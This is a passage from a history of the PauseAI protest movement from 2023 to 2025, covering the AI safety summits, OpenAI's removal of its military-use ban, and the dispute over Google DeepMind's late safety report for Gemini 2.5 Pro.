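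One of the protesters, Kabir Kumar, told her that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to become an adult. He expected any intelligence smarter than humans to take the resources people need, or to make the planet unlivable without caring, perhaps by causing a nuclear winter to cool its servers. The example is far-fetched, but people who worry about extinction commonly argue that an AI could kill people without hating them if its goals were incompatible with their survival. A local man, John Angus, was more worried about work. He told Rowley that there were no jobs in Bletchley except in nail bars and takeaways, and that AI would probably take over.

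The guests inside included LeCun, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to DW's *AI*. On the first day, the British government published a declaration agreed to by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and names problems of control as a source of risk. Protesters outside DeepMind had raised much the same concerns six months earlier.

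In the declaration, the governments agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They asked companies to test their systems for safety, recommended regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate", and agreed to meet again in 2024. The declaration did not call for a pause, limit training or impose any binding duties. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed more concrete results, including its new AI Safety Institute, which would test models, and a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio.

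Meindertsma called the declaration a small first step and said the world needed binding international treaties. He cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons.

His examples show that countries can agree to give up a technology, but both were easier cases than AI. Manufacturers had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers. Governments and investors expect enormous gains from AI, and nothing else offers the same gains at lower risk.

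The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* was more positive, arguing that the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety" despite the criticism. Both judgments can be right, because China and the United States had signed the same warning for the first time, but every company remained free to train whatever it liked. There is no sign that the protest changed the text, since Clifford had ruled out a pause before the protesters arrived.

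### What a summit offered protesters

Even so, a summit suited PauseAI. The group wanted a treaty, which only governments could sign, and the ministers at Bletchley represented most of the countries that would have to agree to a global pause. The date was also public well in advance, so volunteers in Melbourne and Copenhagen had time to organise and a reason to choose the same Saturday.

Reporters came to Bletchley anyway, so protesters could hope for coverage. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023) lists 27 digital news items between 30 October and 6 November for a separate open letter about the summit. PauseAI's page about its own protest mentions one article, in New Scientist, though Rowley's report shows there was at least one other. The protesters had to compete for attention with everyone else commenting on AI that week. On the second day, The Citizens aimed online advertisements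 at delegates inside the building, accusing Sunak of letting technology platforms control him, according to the group's *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023).

Elmore thought that protests against companies attracted more press coverage. The Meta protest had brought her almost more interest from journalists than she could handle. The October protest was probably bigger and certainly took place in more cities, but it got less attention than she had expected. She was not sure why, but she guessed that reporters could easily follow a story about people standing outside a company's building who wanted it to stop what it was doing, and that a protest in a California park about a meeting in England was confusing. She also suspected that many journalists already had complaints about Meta and were glad of an excuse to write about them.

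PauseAI continued to direct protests at both AI companies and summits. Elmore chose OpenAI for her next protest, partly because the conflict would be easier to understand. In May 2024, PauseAI held another international day of protest before the Seoul summit.

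## 2024: OpenAI's military clause and the protests before the Seoul summit

The next protest PauseAI lists after Bletchley Park was three months later, on 12 February 2024, outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Holly Elmore had planned a general protest against the company, but she added a demand about military use after OpenAI quietly changed its rules on it in January.

### The words OpenAI removed

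Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned customers from using ChatGPT and its other services for activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy without an announcement. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the two versions. The new policy prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare".

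The change matters most for military work that doesn't involve weapons. A language model can write code, process purchase orders or help an analyst read reports. The old policy seemed to forbid a defence ministry from using it for any of these tasks. Under the new policy, whether such uses are allowed depends on what counts as harm, and it is unclear whether a clerk who uses ChatGPT to order fuel for a bomber has harmed anyone.

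OpenAI gave two explanations. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary people around the world were now using its tools and building their own versions of ChatGPT. He said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use OpenAI's tools to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. But he would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

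Felix added in a later email that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, and mentioned a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a fuller statement in Verdict, the project was to create tools for securing open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. OpenAI said it had not been clear whether its old ban on "military" use allowed this.

The DARPA explanation is more convincing. "Military and warfare" is easy to understand, so deleting it did little to make the policy more readable, but it removed an obstacle to working with the Pentagon. The Independent's *OpenAI* quoted a line in the new policy about giving customers "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", which sounds more like a loosening of the rules than a clarification.

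Critics worried about what the new wording left open. Heidy Khlaaf, engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a clear ban with an emphasis on flexibility and obeying the law, although much military activity is lawful. She expected the errors and biases of language models to make military operations less precise and increase civilian deaths. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought OpenAI could now support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, as long as it did not work on the weapon itself. She said it would be "disingenuous" for a company to do this and claim it had no part in weapons.

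The practical effect of the change is less clear. In 2023, OpenAI had refused to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban, and some US military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT-based bots for paperwork. A usage policy also covers only a company's public service, and the company can agree to different terms with a large customer in a separate contract. The old ban was therefore weaker than it looked, but OpenAI had at least stated it publicly, and few people would have noticed its removal if reporters hadn't compared the two versions of the policy.

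### 12 February at OpenAI

Elmore said the day after the protest that she had started planning it about a month and a half ahead, before the military story came out. After it did, she made reversing the policy change her "small ask", a narrow, topical demand that gives reporters a reason to write about a protest. Her "big ask" was still to pause AI, and she thought most onlookers would only ever learn about that.

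Her October protest had drawn little press coverage, so this was a sensible response. OpenAI could also have met the small demand fairly easily by restoring the old wording, whereas a pause would have meant giving up its main business plan.

PauseAI (2024) invited people to come from 4:30 to 6 pm, when employees would be leaving work. The group demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. PauseAI argued that nobody could trust the company if it could revise its ethical boundaries "out of convenience".

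The rest of the invitation was about AGI. PauseAI cited Sam Altman's view that developers should slow down if their models were improving in ways they didn't fully understand. In another interview, Altman had called predicting a new model's abilities a "fun guessing game" for his employees. PauseAI concluded that by his own standard, it was time to stop. Altman could have replied that being unable to predict a model's exact abilities is different from not understanding why it improves, but he would have struggled to claim that OpenAI fully understood either.

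The technology news site VentureBeat reported that "dozens" of protesters came, which fits with the 25 people Elmore claimed for the Meta protest and the 30 to 40 that a participant estimated in San Francisco that October. The protesters pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced AI. OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly. PauseAI had also advertised a protest in Britain on the same day, at a location it had yet to choose, but its list of past protests includes only the San Francisco one for that date.

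### Two groups with different objections

PauseAI's partner was No AGI, the name under which Sam Kirchner organised protests and ran social media accounts before he cofounded StopAI later that year. In a statement posted online with a WIRED report in November 2025, PauseAI US said it had done most of the organising. By then Kirchner was the subject of a police alert, so the group had good reason to play down his role. But VentureBeat had described Elmore as PauseAI's lead organiser in 2024, and PauseAI had called Kirchner a co-organiser in its invitation.

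According to the same statement, PauseAI US consults the authorities and building security before its protests. It rejects signs that could suggest violence, such as by showing blood, and a volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. These practices are much more cautious than the tactics Kirchner wanted to use.

The two groups also disagreed about AGI. Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted "a global, indefinite pause" until AGI was safe. Kirchner thought nobody should build it. He preferred whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) because it would keep human thought at the forefront.

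Kirchner worried about what he called the "psychological threat". Many people find meaning in their work, and they would lose it if AGI did everything for them, even if AGI never hurt anyone. A proof that AGI was safe would meet PauseAI's condition for ending a pause, but it would make Kirchner's problem worse, because employers could then hand over more work without fear. His alternative does not obviously help, because a copied brain that ran faster than the original and never slept could take people's jobs too.

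These differences mattered little on the day because both groups wanted OpenAI to stop, but they help explain why the alliance did not last.

### Why a pause campaign talked about the Pentagon

Elmore mainly argued that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. She told VentureBeat that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but when it did so that November, he was back within days. She said OpenAI had now dropped its military ban just as easily, and asked what the point of such policies was if they did not stop the company from doing anything it wanted.

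Someone with no objection to defence work could reasonably accept this argument. Companies often edit their terms of service, and changing one clause matters much less than releasing a dangerous AI system. But Elmore was asking whether the public could rely on a safety promise that a company was free to delete, and the January rewrite suggests that the public could not.

Elmore's press release wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission to make sure AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI had changed only its usage policy. Elmore said she had quoted the charter in an early draft and then started using the word for both documents without noticing. She also made the mistake when talking to people, and eventually half believed that OpenAI had done something much more serious than it had.

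Once Elmore noticed the error, she spent hours tracking down copies, added a note to the corrected versions and told the protesters in their group chat. Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought this was not enough and sent her a draft post accusing her of deceptive practices. By her account, he wanted her to do more to correct the error or to drop the military demand. She answered that it was an honest mistake and that she would have held the protest anyway.

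Her explanation is believable, but the corrected invitation was still somewhat misleading. Readers learned that OpenAI had deleted a ban on military use and was taking the Pentagon as a client, and many probably imagined weapons. But the work OpenAI had described was cybersecurity, it was also discussing how to prevent suicides among veterans, and its policy still banned weapons. PauseAI could have included these facts and still argued that OpenAI might drop the weapons ban next. Leaving them out was a bad idea for a campaign that asked people to distrust OpenAI for being careless about its commitments.

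Some people who shared Elmore's fears had a more basic objection. In an online exchange with her, one of them cited the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman. He had argued that a pause would do more good later, when AI was speeding up its own development, and that pausing too early would use up political goodwill and might waste society's chance. Shulman was more open to a binding agreement among the great powers.

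Elmore replied that nobody can time a political demand so precisely. "To get a pause at any time you have to start asking now," she wrote, because people become more willing to support an idea as they get used to it. Her reply is a persuasive defence of campaigning, but it does not settle when a pause should begin. A campaigner could ask now for a pause that starts only when AI reaches an agreed level of danger.

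### OpenAI's later military work

In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the US military and national security establishment. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters again in early March 2026, days after the company announced a deal with the Department of Defense. Local News Matters (2026) described "a crowd" with signs such as "QuitGPT", while Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* called it "a small throng" and quoted chants against robot war and AI surveillance.

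That protest was about a contract rather than building more powerful AI, so it falls outside this history. It also doesn't prove that the January 2024 change led to the deal, but the deal fits Suchman's reading of the new policy much better than it fits OpenAI's explanation that the change was for readability.

### 13 May: thirteen countries

PauseAI held its second international protest day on 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI summit in Seoul. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. In October 2023 there had probably been seven protests in six countries.

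The demands had changed little. In an early draft of its call for the protest, PauseAI (2024) repeated October's requests to policymakers, companies and people invited to the summit. It complained that the AI safety laws then in preparation would neither prevent nor delay superintelligence. It also said that more than 70% of people in surveys wanted to slow AI down and more than 60% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence.

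According to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024), PauseAI thought the summit's main goal should be to set up an international AI safety agency. Altman had suggested a similar agency. PauseAI asked the few ministers who would be in Seoul to be "the adults in the room".

Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, said in a statement quoted by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that "the 22 people inside that room in Seoul" were the only ones with the power to stop the race. He exaggerated, because ministers usually need the approval of their governments, and often of a parliament, before they can agree to a treaty. But his claim gave protesters a small group of people to appeal to and a deadline.

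### San Francisco and the launch of GPT-4o

KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky 'Frontier' Tech* reported about a dozen protesters outside OpenAI that morning. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." Another read "When in doubt, pause."

As in February, the protesters were appealing to employees as well as to the company. In a post on X at the time, quoted by DailyAI, PauseAI said that AGI was "not inevitable" because building it took large numbers of highly paid engineers, an unbroken supply of extremely complex hardware and a public willing to let companies gamble with its future. PauseAI was answering people who thought, as OpenAI had suggested in 2023, that somebody would build superintelligence whatever anyone did. The post helps explain the appeal to employees, because if the work depends on a fairly small number of specialists,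 they could slow it down by leaving.

A few resignations would probably not achieve much, because OpenAI could afford to hire replacements. An employee worried about safety might also reasonably think that leaving would give more influence to colleagues who weren't. The protesters' best answer is that someone who resigns publicly can warn outsiders more easily than a current employee can. There is no sign that anyone quit because of the protest.

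On the same day, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 that could handle sound and video and, according to the company, read a person's mood from their face. The timing seems to have been a coincidence, since PauseAI had picked the date with the Seoul summit in mind, but it helped the protesters. KQED put the launch and the protest in the same headline, so a dozen people got coverage alongside the biggest AI news of the day. OpenAI did not return KQED's request for comment.

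The pause PauseAI wanted might not have stopped GPT-4o. The group wanted to halt models more powerful than GPT-4, and GPT-4o's most visible improvements were in speed and the kinds of input it could take. DailyAI called it "more powerful", but a developer could easily have argued that speed and a voice made it a better product but not a more powerful model. Disputes like this may explain why PauseAI's October 2024 proposal included numerical limits.

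Liron Shapira, PauseAI's spokesperson at the protest, told KQED that AI companies were only "a few more steps of progress" away from systems that exceeded human intelligence, and that nobody knew how to control such a system. He wanted regulators in Seoul to establish that companies had no right to release ever more advanced systems on their own authority.

### London

Gordon counted "20 or so" people in London outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe". Gideon Futerman, the Oxford student who had protested against Altman at UCL a year before, gave a speech. He said AI companies had shown they "cannot be trusted" by how they treated their workers and by taking other people's work to train their models. Like Elmore in February, he took a company's behaviour in smaller matters as evidence of how it would behave when much more was at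 stake.

Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for her work had fallen a lot since the release of ChatGPT, but she said her main reason for coming was the danger from future models. She cited warnings from AI researchers and chief executives, which she thought were not reaching the public.

Another protester, Anthony Bailey, accepted that AI could do a lot of good but worried about incentives, because he expected the systems that people could most easily lose control of to be the most profitable. This is plausible, since a program that can work by itself for days saves its owner far more labour than one that needs an instruction every minute, but also gives people fewer chances to notice when something is going wrong. Bailey concluded that companies would build such systems unless someone convinced them of the danger.

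Protesters who cited experts were right that many experts were worried, but there was no consensus on how serious the danger was. Gordon quoted Yann LeCun of Meta, who said that people were "exploiting the fear about the technology".

### Countries and people

The count of thirteen countries is almost no guide to how many people took part, because three people with a sign can add a country to the total.

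DailyAI counted 14 cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. KQED reported on a protest in San Francisco, so the United States had at least two. This fits Gordon's count of 13 countries only if every other country had one. PauseAI also gives 13 countries in its list of milestones and names the same six as Gordon in the same order, so it may be repeating her article.

Reporters gave figures only for San Francisco, where about a dozen people protested, and London, where about 20 did. If all 14 cities had crowds of that size, the total would be between 170 and 280. The real number was probably lower, since unusually many people in San Francisco and London work on AI or worry about it. A similar calculation for October 2023 gave a ceiling of about 250. The number of countries had doubled in seven months, but there is no good evidence that the number of protesters had grown.

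Turnout in San Francisco may well have fallen, from a participant's estimate of 30 to 40 in October and "dozens" in February to about a dozen in May. The evidence for a decline is weak, because different people made these counts and the May protest was on a Monday morning, when many people were at work. But the counts do suggest that PauseAI was better at finding organisers in new countries than at bringing more people to each protest.

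### What the Seoul summit produced

South Korea and Britain hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. It was smaller than the Bletchley Park summit and took place partly online. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it a "mini summit" and judged that it had kept up the previous year's momentum. KQED, citing Reuters, had reported beforehand that far fewer participants would attend, and that Brazil's government and the software organisation Mozilla were staying away.

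The governments did not agree to a pause or begin work on a treaty. The magazine Dazed considered the Seoul Declaration the most concrete result. The European Union and ten countries signed it, promising to develop "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI with the help of a network of national safety institutes. Britain also announced £8.5 million in grants for AI safety research.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it was not among the ten countries. This was a step backwards for PauseAI, which wanted a treaty that bound everyone. Governments that doubted China would ever stop now had less reason to think a global pause was possible.

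AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul, which proved more useful to protesters than the declaration. The commitments had no legal force, so a company that broke one risked some embarrassment but no fine. Still, the companies had made them to several governments at a public summit, so they were much harder to withdraw than the customer terms Elmore had relied on in February, which OpenAI had every right to edit. Outsiders could also check whether the companies kept them.

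A protest about a broken commitment can also attract people who would not support a pause, such as those who think extinction very unlikely but believe companies should keep their safety promises. PauseAI used this approach in 2025, when it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments.

A company can keep a promise about safety and still train stronger models, so protesters who ask only that it keep such promises may win and be no closer to a pause. Elmore's distinction between a small ask and a big ask partly addresses this, as long as people remember the big one.

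### The rest of the year

PauseAI called one more international protest in 2024. Its invitation to a protest at the University of Victoria in Canada gave the occasion as the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, due to take place in San Francisco in November (PauseAI, 2024). The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had announced the network at the Seoul summit.

PauseAI asked people to protest in London on 21 November and tell the British government to "come back from San Francisco with a treaty". The group argued that nobody has rigorous guarantees that people can control AI systems.

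The demand did not suit the meeting very well. Those attending what PauseAI described as the next AI safety summit were institutes that study and test AI models, and they could not negotiate a treaty. At best, they could work on the tests that treaty inspectors would need.

*Pause AI & Stop AGI International Protest! Greece* (2024) invited people to protest at the harbour of Skopelos, a small Greek island. The organiser hoped to put the island "on a map of international solidarity", and complained about inequality and the failures of politics and markets as well as the risk of extinction. These complaints were much broader than PauseAI's usual message.

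No turnout figures seem to exist for Victoria, London or Skopelos, and the invitations alone do not prove that anyone came. The November protests appear to have had much less press coverage than those in May, when reporters could cover a protest alongside a product launch or a summit of world leaders.

StopAI was preparing to block the entrance to OpenAI's office. PauseAI kept its protests lawful and focused on summits. It called its next international protest for 7 to 11 February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris.

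## February to July 2025: the Paris summit and Google DeepMind's safety promises

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit at Bletchley Park had been called the AI Safety Summit, and PauseAI thought the agenda had changed as well as the name. In *Next International Protest*, its call for demonstrations from 7 to 11 February, PauseAI complained that the organisers had included the future of work, innovation and culture but had given "very little time to AI Safety".

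The London organisers were angrier. They wrote on their Luma sign-up page, *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, that France had "caved to lobbying pressure" and was refusing to discuss the threat of extinction. They asked the British government to do better.

PauseAI wanted the delegates to start work on treaties against serious and existential risks, and to plan international bodies that could enforce those treaties. It mentioned a pause only when it introduced itself at the end, not as one of these requests. Governments that had barely scheduled a discussion of safety were not going to agree to a pause that week, so the first task was to get safety back on the agenda.

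### Eighteen cities, few people

PauseAI listed protests in 18 cities in 16 countries, compared with 14 cities in 13 countries the previous May. Twelve of the cities were in Europe, three of them in Norway. The others were New York, Victoria, Melbourne, Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djamena. When PauseAI published the list, it had no details for Zurich or Milan. The New York organisers planned to protest on three consecutive days. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* also mentioned 17 other protests. The French branch planned a day of talks in Paris on the eve of the summit, according to Pause IA's *Presentation Document*.

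PauseAI reports in its list of milestones that Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo took part for the first time. The list of planned protests had included Kinshasa but no Kenyan city, so the Kenyans presumably joined late. The milestones don't include Chad or the Republic of the Congo, so the protests in N'Djamena and Brazzaville may not have happened. New countries matter to PauseAI because it wants every member of the United Nations to sign its treaty, although very few frontier models come from outside the United States and China.

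Nobody seems to have published a total turnout. The London sign-up page showed seven people going, and PauseAI's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia* recorded that 13 went. These figures are unreliable because people can register and stay at home, or turn up without registering. If every city had drawn between 7 and 13 people, the total would have been about 130 to 230, roughly the most that the coordinated days of 2023 and 2024 could have drawn. PauseAI called the February protest larger than the one before Seoul. It was probably held in more places, but London had drawn about 20 people in May 2024 and may well have drawn fewer this time.

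### Did Paris drop safety?

About 60 countries signed the summit's declaration. They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). Safety was only one of the seven qualities listed. The signatories also promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as disinformation, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. These problems are real, but far from the "catastrophic" harm that governments had acknowledged at Bletchley Park fifteen months earlier.

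Money got far more attention. Pillaudin (2025) reported in *Sommet IA*, written for a French art newspaper, that the summit ended with investment announcements worth several hundred billion. She complained that this had left little room for culture, one of the subjects PauseAI thought had displaced safety. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit "We want to accelerate", as quoted in *AI Action Summit* by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. The group was also dismayed, but it worried about AI in public services and a slide into "techno-fascism" rather than extinction.

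PauseAI's complaint about the agenda therefore holds up fairly well, but the list of signatories suggests that the agenda was not its biggest problem. The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to a Guardian report excerpted in *AI Action Summit* (Coste, 2025). The American vice president, JD Vance, had told the summit that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, as reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). China, which had stayed out of the Seoul Declaration, signed, as did India and Kenya.

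A treaty to halt frontier training would be nearly useless without the United States. The US government would not sign the summit's broad statement of principles, so it was unlikely to accept limits on its own companies, even if Macron had devoted both days to extinction risk. The London protesters had asked Britain to do better than France. Britain did break with France, but nothing suggests it did so to press for the treaty they wanted.

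After Paris, PauseAI had less reason to expect much from summits. Its next target was a promise Google had made at the summit before Paris.

### What Google had promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The signatories promised to publish a general safety framework before the Paris summit, and made several promises about how they would handle each frontier model. Three of the numbered paragraphs matter here:

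- Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it. It should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VII, it is open with the public about how it has done this, unless openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.
- Under paragraph VIII, it explains "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks.

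The companies also said they would report publicly what their models could and could not do. They did not set a deadline for reporting on each model or define when a model counts as deployed, so Google's critics and defenders could argue over both points.

### When the safety report appeared

Developers usually publish a model card (also called a system card) with a new model. It describes what the model can do and how the developer tested it. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and from press reports, which agree on most of them:

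- On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. It claimed to lead common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and published nothing about safety tests.
- On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental.
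- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card without any mention of outside testers. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight.
- On 28 April, Google replaced it with a 17-page version. Its tests had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.
- In late June, Google appeared to publish a longer report, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

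PauseAI said that none of the documents Google published up to June named the testers or stated whether any government had been involved.

### Whether this broke the promise

PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and explicitly violating paragraph VIII. The first charge is weaker. Google said it had assessed the model before release, as paragraph I requires, and the paragraph does not require a company to publish the results the same day. The words "as appropriate" also let the company decide whether it needs outside evaluators.

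PauseAI did not always include those two words. On the sign-up page for its June protest, it said Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release", which presented a step Google should consider as one it was required to take. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), on the group's own website, includes the qualification.

Google's conduct is much harder to defend under Paragraph VIII. Because the paragraph says "if at all," Google could have complied by admitting that no outsider had tested the model. Fortune asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American government's AI institute, and Google did not answer. The paragraph sets no deadline, so a defender could say that an explanation might still come. But on that reading, a company could delay its answer forever without breaking the promise.

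Google had also made an earlier promise that applied more directly to the missing report. In July 2023, it told the White House that it would publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant public release more powerful than the current frontier. Transformer pointed this out within days of the release, which it called "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". PauseAI mentioned the White House promise but based its case on the Seoul promise. This made sense for a protest in London, because Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit. PauseAI also wanted to protect the standing of the summits, and the president to whom Google made the 2023 promise had left office.

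Google's main defence was that the model was experimental. Doshi said the company released such models in a limited way, collected feedback and improved them, then published a model card at the full launch. That would be reasonable for a small trial, but Google had already deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro, in any ordinary sense of the word, by opening it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

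When the first model card appeared, Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager". He thought Google had either released the model before finishing its safety tests, or finished them and was holding back the results until the full launch. He also objected to publishing one report per family, because a version trained further for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

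Only Google knew which of Bankston's two explanations was right. Either it had done the tests and the public had only been waiting for the paperwork, or hundreds of millions of people had been using a frontier model that nobody had properly checked.

### 30 June in King's Cross

PauseAI returned to Google DeepMind's London offices at about 5.30 pm on Monday 30 June. Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller had picketed the company in the same part of King's Cross two years earlier. This time protesters staged a mock trial on the doorstep in Handyside Street, Loubser reports in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

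The protest's slogan was "AI companies are less regulated than sandwich shops". Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress about AI and had flown in from Philadelphia, made the same comparison with meat packers and hairdressers. The slogan is somewhat exaggerated, because AI companies also have to obey data protection and consumer law. But a council inspector can check a sandwich shop's fridge, while Google decided what to reveal about Gemini and when. The slogan also made sense to people who had never heard of a model card.

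The protesters also had concerns beyond the missing report. Bergman said that without regulation AI would "kill you and your kids". Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, thought it incredibly likely that everyone would die if anyone built an AI that people could not control. Ella Hughes, the organiser, said that AI was already taking jobs, and that German law graduates were struggling to find work because firms used AI for tasks once given to beginners.

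Google DeepMind gave the local paper the same statement before and after the protest, saying it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely" and would "continue to evolve" its testing and reporting. Foot's article *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* included the statement three days before the protest. The company did not mention Seoul or say who had tested the model.

PauseAI expected more than 100 people, and its sign-up page showed 100 going. A survey of that summer's AI demonstrations put the turnout at about 60, while someone who later examined the growth of PauseAI's British protests thought it was closer to 75. PauseAI called it the group's biggest protest yet. Miller recalled that in about the spring of 2025, when he began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The best estimate for San Francisco in October 2023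 was 30 to 40. If these figures are right, this was PauseAI's largest protest in a single place, though its coordinated protest days probably drew more people in total.

PauseAI held the protest alongside PauseCon, its first training event, which brought about 60 volunteers from around the world to London to learn how to organise and speak in public. Nobody has said how many of them went on to King's Cross, but they may have made up most of the crowd. Miller has since described pairing the two events as a deliberate method, because people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest and organisers can then invite them to both. This is a good way to increase turnout, but a crowd of 60 that includes visiting activists is weaker evidence of local support than 60 Londoners would be.

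### From a pause to a publication date

PauseAI told people that the message was simple: "Stick to your commitments." It asked Google DeepMind for three things:

- Google should accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent groups involved in testing, and give the exact dates of their tests.

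This was a big change from the demand for a pause. PauseAI had never managed to define the provably safe AI that would end a pause, but anyone could check that 22 days had passed between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the publication of its model card. Google also could not dismiss the demand as naive or extreme, because it had signed the promise itself. And Google could meet all three requests without waiting for its rivals or for a treaty.

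PauseAI said its ultimate goal was still a moratorium on frontier AI development, but conceded that current models weren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. The case for caring about a late report was therefore mostly about precedent, because a company that can ignore its promises while the risks are low will be much harder to hold to them when the risks are high and competition is fiercer.

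Timely reports would help outsiders notice a dangerous model, but somebody would still need the power to stop its release. The hunger strikers who sat outside DeepMind later that year asked for much more than timely reports.

Other AI companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool released in February, 22 days late, and declined to publish one for its GPT-4.1 model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by the end of August. Miller told TIME that PauseAI was concerned about other apparent violations too, and had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. A London group with a few dozen protesters has to choose a building it can reach, but this meant that Google took the blame for a practice it shared with its competitors.

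### The politicians' letter

PauseAI volunteers then emailed their representatives to ask them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, repeated the three requests almost word for word. It had 60 signatories according to press reports and 63 according to the website. They included former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and two bishops. Some sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and others in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

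The letter mentioned the risk of human extinction but did not call for a pause, which probably helped it win signatures from more than ten parties.

Google again said that it was fulfilling its commitments, but this time it also answered the question it had avoided since April. It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after the model's release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. Google also said that the outside testers included the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Sharing the model after release did not necessarily break paragraph I, which left outside evaluations to the company's judgment and mentioned each company's home government, in Google's case the American one.

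The answer came five months after the release and met part of PauseAI's third request. Miller has since said that Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it that autumn. The campaign may have helped, but Google had also given the institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, so it may just have resumed its earlier practice.

Miller told TIME after the dispute that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign, before he became technology minister, that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its AI regulation plans to stay closer to the Trump administration.

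## October 2024 to December 2025: office blockades and hunger strikes

StopAI, a San Francisco group much smaller than PauseAI, began obstructing OpenAI nine months before PauseAI held its mock trial in King's Cross. Its members blocked a road and then the company's doors, accepting that they might go to jail. Like the blockades, the hunger strikes that three men began outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025 didn't need a crowd.

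### How StopAI began

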